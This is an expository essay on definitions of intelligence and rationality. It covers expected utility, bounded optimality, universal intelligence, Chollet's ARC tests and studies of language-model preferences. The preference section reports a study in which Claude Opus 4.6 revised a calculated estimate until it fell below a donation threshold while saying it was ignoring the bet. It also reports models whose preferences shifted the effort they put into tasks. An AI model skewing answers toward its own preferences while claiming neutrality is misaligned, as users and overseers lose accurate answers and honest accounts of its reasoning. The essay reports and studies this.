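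These proposals told people to maximize expected utility without showing that a rational person had to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied an argument in the 1940s by starting from conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against these conditions, uses the standard set of four:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
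- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both cases.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The theorem describes the agent's choices and does not imply that the agent calculates anything.

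The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. After three trades, this person has B again and less money. The argument is persuasive about agents who act on every preference, but a sensible person might notice the pattern and refuse the third trade.

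### Agents and expected utility

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an agent mathematically. A percept is what the agent receives from its environment at one moment, and its percept history is everything it has received so far. An agent function assigns an action to every possible percept history. The action changes the state of the environment, the new state produces another percept (which may reveal only part of that state), and the cycle repeats. A utility function scores the whole course of events.

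To choose an action, a rational agent considers every possible outcome *o* of each available action *a*. It multiplies the probability of the outcome, given the action and the evidence *e* from its percepts, by the utility of the outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *e*) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*

It then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, and a failed delivery is worth nothing. Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and is worth 10 if it succeeds, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Route B succeeds with probability 0.5 and is worth 20 if it succeeds, perhaps because it passes a second customer, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 20 = 10. The rational choice is B, even though the robot will fail half the time. A failure doesn't make the choice irrational, because under this definition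 an action's rationality depends on what one could expect of it beforehand.

It is less clear whose expectations count. Russell and Subramanian say that a perfectly rational agent uses its own beliefs, so a robot that wrongly believes route B is hopeless is rational to take route A. But when they calculate how good an agent is, they use the probabilities its designer assigns to the environments it might face, and by that measure the robot does worse than it could. Using the designer's probabilities fits the ordinary meaning of intelligence better, since an agent that acts sensibly on absurd beliefs is not very intelligent.

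An agent function doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its actions. Written out in full for conversations, an agent function would resemble Block's table of stored replies. A program that works out the same replies has the same agent function, so the table and the program are equally intelligent under a definition based only on actions. Poole and Mackworth accept this consequence, since they hold that agents with the same effect in the world are equally good. Russell and Subramanian can avoid it in practice because they also consider which agent functions a real machine can carry out.

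### Four kinds of rationality

The formula leaves out the time the robot spends calculating. Suppose the delay from working out the expected utilities reduces the robot's utility by 4. The robot will choose B, which has an expected utility of 10, but the delay lowers that to 6. A robot with a simple rule, such as taking the route that is more likely to succeed, chooses A at once and does better, with an expected utility of 9.

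Russell and Subramanian distinguish four kinds of rationality that differ in how they account for the computation needed to choose an action. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility immediately. Such an agent can exist only in trivial environments, because computing the best action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to deliberate. Much of the theory of AI aimed at calculative rationality, although a chess program of this kind might need 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game allows.

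Metalevel rationality is meant to fix this by including the thinking in the choice. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of calculations to perform and action to take. But deciding what to think about also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. If the robot spent 2 on deciding whether to calculate, it would be left with 7 even if it then correctly took route A without calculating.

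Bounded optimality concerns the choice of programs rather than actions. A machine has limited speed and memory, so only a finite number of programs can run on it, and at least one of these will do best on average in the environments where the machine will work. A bounded-optimal agent runs such a program. Some program is therefore certain to meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. The table shows what each kind of agent does in the example.

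| Kind of rationality | What the robot does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Takes B immediately | 10, but impossible in practice |
| Calculative | Calculates, then takes B | 6 |
| Metalevel | Decides not to calculate, then takes A | 9, less the cost of deciding |
| Bounded optimality | Follows a rule that picks A | 9 |

The example is an instance of a theorem Russell and Subramanian prove for simple machines. If each unit of running time reduces the result's value by the same amount, the best program is the single decision procedure with the highest expected value after subtracting that reduction. The robot should therefore calculate only if the time spent calculating reduces the value by less than 1, the gain from choosing B over A.

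The best program also depends on the kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that reads postcodes and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If the next letter's arrival time is known exactly, the machine should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If the next letter may come at any moment, running a quick, crude procedure before a slower one can be better, because the machine then has an answer to fall back on.

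Das, a computer scientist who also favours bounded optimality, points out two of this approach's limits. The first is that a program is optimal only for an expected set of problems, and it is not obvious which problems to expect. Suppose that on one journey in ten, route B is worth 200 instead of 20, giving it an expected utility of 100. A robot that calculates every time now averages 19, or 15 after subtracting the utility lost by calculating, while the quick rule still averages 9. The quick rule can therefore be the better of the two programs in one town and much the worse in another. The second limit is that finding the best program is usually an intractable problem, so designers can rarely prove that they have found it. Russell and Subramanian partly anticipated this by defining a weaker standard, which roughly requires a program to do as well as the best one when given a machine that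 is faster by some constant factor.

Bounded optimality grew out of Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, a term he introduced in 1957. Simon suggested that people often stop at the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Russell and Subramanian think this describes real decision-makers well but gives a designer no general method, since someone still has to decide what is good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to current AI agents. An agent that writes software, for example, constantly makes metalevel decisions about how much computation and money to use on a decision and when to take up a person's time with a question.

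### Is a thermostat intelligent?

According to Russell and Subramanian, an agent is just a physical thing that "we wish to view" in terms of its perceptions and actions. What counts as an agent therefore depends partly on the observer, as does what "we associate" with human minds. A thermostat can be viewed as an agent because it perceives a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off. Russell lists thermostats among agents, along with people, corporations and nations, as do Poole and Mackworth.

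Calling a thermostat an agent does not commit anyone to calling it intelligent. By Russell's criterion, however, an ordinary household thermostat is very intelligent, because it keeps the room at the right temperature almost all the time, more reliably than most people achieve their own objectives. The criterion therefore cannot be defended against the charge of over-inclusiveness by saying that intelligence comes in degrees and a thermostat has hardly any.

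Bounded optimality doesn't help here either. A simple thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, and the usual rule for when to do so may well be the best one it could follow. The thermostat would then be bounded-optimal, but a person would not be, because a person could nearly always have used their brain better. Russell and Subramanian's standard measures how well a program uses its machine, which is useful to a designer, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the result is.

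A thermostat has little intelligence by Poole and Mackworth's criteria, as expected. It acts appropriately, but it doesn't learn or consider long-term consequences, and the only change of goal it can handle is a new setting. It therefore scores well on one criterion and close to zero on the rest. However, this definition is more complicated, with four criteria and no rule for weighting them. The alternative is to keep Russell's criterion and apply it across many situations and objectives, as the fourth edition of the textbook does with the words "novel situations". An agent's degree of intelligence then depends on the range of situations and objectives it can handle, which is very small for a thermostat.

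### How people depart from the axioms

People are the standard examples of intelligent agents, yet their choices regularly break the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. In their 1979 paper introducing prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to imagine two choices involving sums in Israeli pounds. A typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Choice | Option | Share who chose it |
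|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| 1 | An 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| 2 | A 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| 2 | A 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

Preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 can be rational, even though the gamble pays 3,200 on average, because the last 1,000 may matter less than the first. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, this choice means that U(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × U(4,000). Preferring a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 means that 0.2 × U(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × U(3,000), or, dividing by 0.25, that 0.8 × U(4,000) is greater than U(3,000). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the independence condition requires people to choose the same way in each. At least 45% did not, because 80% of the group chose the certain 3,000 and 65% of the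 same group chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two responses to such findings. Some theories of rationality dismiss human limitations as irrelevant to how people ought to choose, while others try to accommodate them. Russell can give the first response, because his definition sets a standard that agents can meet to different degrees and doesn't imply that people meet it fully. He also points out that AI does not aim to copy people, much of whose behaviour is an accident of evolution.

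According to the view psychologists call resource rationality, many apparent mistakes come from good programs running on limited brains. Kahneman and Tversky's participants may have followed two rules of thumb, taking a sure gain when one was available and ignoring small differences between probabilities. Outside the laboratory, these rules save effort and do little harm, because people seldom know probabilities to within five percentage points, and a promised 80% chance may turn out to be much lower. The rules give inconsistent answers when an experimenter states the probabilities exactly, but a program that did better in the experiment might do worse in ordinary life.

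This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Russell himself says that one can show that human mistakes result from a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions". With enough freedom to choose assumptions about the environment and the time and effort that thinking takes, one could make almost any mistake look optimal. The explanation is more convincing when it makes predictions that researchers can check, such as that people will make fewer mistakes when they have more time or more at stake. Kahneman and Tversky's problem needs only a few seconds of arithmetic, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain why people get it wrong.

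### Do language models have stable objectives?

In what Russell calls the standard model, people define an objective and build a machine to pursue it. A route-finding program has an explicit objective, such as the shortest travel time. Large language models are different. Developers train them first to predict text and then to give answers that people or other evaluators prefer, and users later give them millions of different tasks. Researchers have therefore investigated whether language models have stable preferences of their own.

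The definition does not require such preferences. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, a statement of the problem its designer wants to solve. A user who asks a model to plan a trip can judge the plan by their own wishes, even if the model has no preferences. The model's preferences matter if the phrase "its objectives" is taken literally, or if one is trying to predict what the model will do when its instructions leave it a choice.

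Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a surprising amount of order in these preferences. They had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle of the kind that a money pump exploits, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

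P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the gap is 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Such functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

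*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar consistency in choices between investments. The share of triples without a cycle ranged from 95.7% to 100%. However, the models' relative preference between two investments could change when a third became available, a sign that the presentation of the options affected the choice.

Wasson and colleagues obtained weaker results for moral choices. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a different moral principle, and extracted the probability that the model would call each one worse. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, for a total of 60. In 60% of the sets, a single ranking of the seven principles agreed with the model's more likely answer to every pair. This fell to 13%, or eight sets, when the model had to favour the higher-ranked principle with at least 90% probability, and six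 of those eight came from GPT-5.2. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

The 60% is well above chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and random answers would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 times. The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, although much of it depended on irrelevant features such as which story came first. Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can hide this dependence. When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers given in both orders, so some of the consistency they found may come from the averaging.

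A stricter test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. A model that prefers a modest improvement to some unrelated outcome should also prefer a larger improvement to it. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. In an average of 59.5% of comparisons across 16 model configurations (range 10.1% to 80.1%), the model's preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, since they chose the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when shown both side by side.

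A single small dip is enough to fail this test, and Ajayi and colleagues found that the preferences mostly moved in the right direction. Their results are therefore better evidence that the models' preferences are unreliable than that the models have none. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no steady improvement with size, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Wasson and colleagues ran their models without reasoning, so they may have underestimated how consistent those models can be.

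A model's preferences also change with the task it is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models that were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The models' broad priorities among 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. It is therefore unsafe to quote any one rate as a model's own, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The shift is weaker evidence that the models lack objectives, because a model that aims to suit its readers would also choose differently for Reddit and for a school.

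Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not influence what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some influence when they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But this test resembles the original choices, since both ask models to state a preference. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for what they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The models' rankings were consistent enough to predict 94.4% of choices not used to fit them. Yet judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the texts written for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the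 time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Telling the models to make an effort produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. They wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, so consequences affected their work in extreme cases, but their finer preferences did not. This does not show that the preferences are not real, because a conscientious translator does equally good work for causes they like and causes they merely like less.

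Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences affected their answers even when they were supposed to ignore those preferences. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Many models shifted their estimates toward the side that benefited the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised the figure repeatedly until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The effects were often small, and Betley and colleagues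 do not claim that models pursue these values everywhere. The two studies are compatible if preferences influence judgements that could reasonably go either way but rarely change how well a model does a clearly defined job.

Preferences stated in one setting can also be a poor guide to behavior in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict how they would play economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

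A model that pursues an objective badly may make the same kind of error each time, as if it were pursuing a different objective, or it may err erratically, without reliably pursuing any objective. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) separated these two kinds of error by running models at least 30 times on the same questions and programming tasks. The share of errors that were erratic grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions, but as erratic or more so on the hardest ones.

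The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, even though a larger share of their mistakes were erratic. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones complete much longer tasks. Under the rational-action definition, erratic and steady errors count equally against a machine if they do equal damage to its objective. But they need different remedies, because running a model several times and combining its answers removes much of the erratic error, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed, but does not reduce steady error.

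## Acting well in novel situations

An ordinary thermostat almost always achieves its objective because its designers foresaw every situation it would face. When a setting is fixed and well understood, people can work out the right actions beforehand and build them into a machine. The machine's success is better evidence of its designers' intelligence than of its own. Many definitions therefore require an agent to do well in a wide range of situations, in new ones, or both.

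In 1976, Newell and Simon gave general intelligent action the same scope as human action. As Wang quotes them, such action suits the system's ends and the demands of the environment in "any real situation", within some limits of speed and complexity. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook adds novelty, referring to a "wide variety of novel situations". Psychologists had long used similar words. In a 1952 dictionary of psychology, quoted in Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, J. Drever mentioned "the capacity to meet novel situations".

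Handling many kinds of situations and handling new ones are separate requirements. A machine with a thousand specialised programs could handle a thousand familiar situations and still fail in an unfamiliar one. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of any house can handle new situations, but only of one kind.

### Novel to the machine or to its designer?

A situation may be new to a system even though its developer planned for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore distinguishes two abilities. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer.

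In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A particular puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans knew the general form of such puzzles and had coded his own method for solving them. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

Developers can also prepare a machine by training it on enormous amounts of data. OpenAI trained Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Five had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

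Knowing which situations a machine's engineers foresaw helps predict how it will act in new ones. If the engineers of a self-driving car foresaw everything it has met so far, its good record is weak evidence of how it will handle situations that nobody foresaw. Users may not care who foresaw a situation, since a passenger wants the car to stop for a fallen tree whether or not its engineers thought of fallen trees.

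People do well by the stricter standard. They can learn to play the piano and do linear algebra, though evolution, the nearest thing they have to a developer, did not prepare them for either. Even so, human ability is narrower than it seems. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

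No agent can do well at everything. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A definition of intelligence that requires acting well in many situations therefore needs a way to decide which situations count, and how much.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter informally define an agent's intelligence as how well it can reach its goals across many different environments. Their formal measure counts every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to the simpler ones. They use chess to illustrate why range matters. If somebody changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

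In their framework, an environment receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. The reward measures how well the agent is doing, so each environment has its own goal. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

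Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, give the formula for an agent's overall score:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*), where the sum runs over all computable environments *μ*

V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. It works like an expected utility, and in this section's example it cannot exceed 1. K(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

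Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights for infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The right answer on an intelligence test is 10, and agents likewise score higher under Legg and Hutter's weighting when they expect the simpler pattern.

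Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A generalist earns a reward of 0.6 in each, while a specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0 |
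| **Weighted total** | | | **0.244** | **0.25** |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, although it fails in two of the three environments. To beat it, the generalist would have to score more than about 0.615 in every environment. This is an odd result for a measure that is supposed to reward success across a range of environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full formula. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to the paper, an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below that level.

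The example exaggerates the problem, because the real sum has infinitely many terms and success in a single environment would rarely be enough. Simple environments can also be hard, since a short program can define a hard problem. The rules of chess, for example, are much shorter than a good method of playing it. Conversely, Legg and Hutter point out that a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. But the objection still applies to an agent that does well in simple environments and badly in most complex ones, since it could outscore an agent with more even abilities.

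### How the description language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose environment A takes 5 bits to describe in a second language and environment C takes 2, so that they swap weights. The generalist still scores 0.244, but the specialist now scores only 1/32, or 0.031, so the generalist is now far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

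A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so changing languages lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long text, but Legg and Hutter's weights halve with every bit, so a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how serious this can be. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score in whichever language it is built to use, but scores almost zero in some other language. There is also, for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, a language in which that behaviour scores almost as high as any agent can.

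To make doing nothing look intelligent, they imagine an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something, and then never gives a reward again. They choose a language in which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the total. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", though one of them helped invent the measure.

Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, and one could reasonably exclude them, but it is hard to define a natural one. A 2010 attempt to find one mathematically failed, and if we instead require a short translation into some reference language, we still have to choose the reference. In practice, an ordinary simple language may be good enough. For *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tested agents on environments generated by sampling random programs. Agents that they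 expected to be more intelligent got higher scores, and small changes to the language did not alter the overall pattern. This was the first language they had tried, which is encouraging, but they acknowledge that it is only one data point.

Even with a perfect choice of language, the formula would not require an agent to adapt. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can score well by memorising what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period. Like Block's table of stored replies, this agent would use responses that someone had prepared for every environment, even though each environment might be new to the agent.

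### Wang's definition

Wang avoids this problem by defining intelligence by the conditions a system works under instead of the rewards it collects. He defines it as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system with a complete table of answers would have sufficient knowledge, so using the table would not require intelligence.

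Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has limited speed and memory, works in real time, and is open. Working in real time means that new tasks may arrive at any moment and a late answer may lose its value. Being open means that nobody restricts what the system may be told or asked to do. A doctor in an emergency department works under all three conditions, since patients arrive while she is treating others and some have illnesses she has never seen.

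Wang's condition is stricter than the condition of limited resources in Russell's bounded optimality. A thermostat has very limited resources, but they are sufficient for its one task. On Wang's definition, neither a thermostat nor a pocket calculator has any intelligence. This result is closer to ordinary usage than the result of Russell's criterion.

For Wang, adaptation means that a single system adjusts to its past experience within its own lifetime, so the evolution of a species does not count. A system that adjusts sensibly to its experience is adapting even if the future turns out to be different and the adjustment makes things worse. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a conventional computer program. A fixed ability often works better than intelligence in a stable environment, and neither works in a chaotic one. Intelligence is useful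 when the environment changes slowly enough for the system to learn from it.

Wang developed a reasoning program called NARS on these principles. It combines small steps of inference as it runs, depending on its current beliefs and the time available, rather than following a set procedure for each type of problem. As a result, it may handle the same question differently on two occasions.

Legg and Hutter reject the condition about resources. Wang quotes their view that adding it to a definition is "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. He replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, at least implicitly, and that people do not think it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. Both sides have a point. People are less impressed by a student who needs a week for an hour's exam, but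 they do not think less of a physicist for having a larger brain than a colleague who does equally good work.

Wang also objects, less convincingly, that an agent in Legg and Hutter's environments can change its rewards but not the environment itself. Their framework lets an environment's response depend on everything the agent has done so far, so if an agent burns a bridge, the bridge can still be gone the next day. An agent cannot change the rule that determines how the environment responds, just as people cannot change the laws of physics.

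The more serious problem with Wang's definition is that it separates intelligence from success. A system that constantly revised its beliefs would be adapting even if it still got nearly everything wrong, while one that had learned a great deal and then stopped learning would not, however well it acted. Wang can reply that intelligence comes in degrees, and that one system is more intelligent than another if it acquires knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways or adapts more efficiently. But he gives no way to combine these into one scale, and he doubts that a fixed set of problems can measure intelligence. In some cases his definition fits ordinary usage better than Legg and Hutter's formula, but it is much less exact.

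### Chollet's definition

Chollet tries to measure adaptation exactly. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

In simplified form, his formula for one task is

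intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over many tasks and possible courses of training, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. Chollet measures three of the quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and has not already absorbed. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that one would still have to work out, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

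Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach full skill, which counts as 1, at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4. One learns quickly and needs experience of only 0.4, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The other has to see the same information several times. Chollet counts it each time until the system absorbs it, so its experience might come to 1.0, for a score of 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0), or about 0.33. By this measure, the slow learner is half as intelligent, even though it is equally skilled. If the developer had built the entire solution into a system, it would have nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty and score would both be zero.

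Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter's aim of putting all agents on one universal scale. He thinks comparing two systems is meaningful only on tasks that both can learn, and that for now these tasks should be relevant to humans. This brings back the comparison with people that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. It also makes the weights a matter of choice, which Chollet accepts. He presents his definition as a guide for research rather than the one true definition, so it is a working definition in Wang's sense.

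The formula is hard to apply because, like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can compute. Chollet admits that measuring a system's prior knowledge in full would be impractical, and recommends comparing systems with similar priors. This advice doesn't help much in comparing a person with a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

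People also disagree about whether learning matters more than knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but knows less and makes more mistakes. Chollet's definition treats the adult's knowledge as a product of intelligence, not part of it. In ordinary usage, though, many people would call an experienced judge intelligent without asking how quickly she learned the law. An employer may also prefer a system that can already do the work, even if training it took a vast amount of data.

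### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to accompany his definition. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get every square right.

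The original version had 1,000 tasks, each with its own rule. Chollet kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them. He also tried to avoid anything people learn at school, such as language. The tasks require only ideas he thinks people are born with or develop very early, including objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task.

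ARC tests developer-aware generalization directly, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet himself had acknowledged that he had not yet shown that a good score predicts anything outside the test. He compared his hopes for ARC with Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.

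ARC-AGI has two newer versions. ARC-AGI-2 again uses grids, while ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker in interactive environments, which is closer to the more direct measure Chollet suggested in 2019. The early result for ARC-AGI-2 is from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), and the early result for ARC-AGI-3 is from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The November scores are from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

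| Date | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| March 2026 | Frontier models | ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 environments when the test came out, and eight months later a model could too.

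### Adaptation or preparation?

If the developers had not seen the environments used for scoring, GPT-6.2 Astra cannot have memorised the answers. It must have learned something about each environment while playing, which shows an ability to handle new situations of this kind.

But developers can prepare for a kind of test without knowing the questions. Chollet distinguishes local generalization, such as an image classifier recognising a new cat picture after seeing many others, from broad generalization, such as a robot making coffee in a kitchen that nobody prepared it for. In March 2026, an ARC-AGI-3 environment was closer to a test of broad generalization. By November, developers had had eight months to study the published examples and could have trained models on many similar ones. For those models, a new environment would be closer to a test of local generalization. The scores alone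 do not show how much of the improvement came from such training and how much from a better general ability to adapt.

The same question applies to the difference of almost 30 points between the two set-ups. In Chollet's terms, anything useful that people added to the set-up is part of the system's priors. If the changes gave the model hints about how to play, the 100% score overstates its ability to adapt. If they only removed an obstacle unrelated to the puzzles, the 70.3% score understates it, as a reading test would for someone without their glasses.

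For the same reason, a model's score on a new kind of test is better evidence of adaptation when its developers did not know the test was coming. The March 2026 results come closest to meeting this condition, and they show a very large gap between models and people. Most of the people had probably spent years playing games and using screens, but they had not practised for this test, and their general experience does not obviously explain such a large gap.

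Costs can also differ greatly between systems with similar scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found more than thousandfold differences in efficiency and cited them as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. However, the survey compared performance with cost, whereas Chollet's formula counts information, and a system may be cheap to run because its developers prepared it thoroughly.

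The definitions differ on whether preparation should count against a machine. Chollet's definition counts it against the machine, while for Wang preparation leaves less need for intelligence. For Legg and Hutter, only the reward matters, and the rational-action definition is similar. If developers could prepare a machine for nearly every situation it would meet, it would almost always act well, and few users would notice its inability to adapt until something unexpected happened.

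### Intelligence as adaptivity

Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, suggests that some of these definitions conflict because they are about different things. He distinguishes three kinds of intelligence:

- **Immediate intelligence** is rationality in the here and now.
- **Cumulative intelligence** adds learning, so that the system goes on improving throughout its life.
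- **Full-spectrum intelligence** adds ten more features, among them language, feelings, self-awareness, collaboration and generality across problems.

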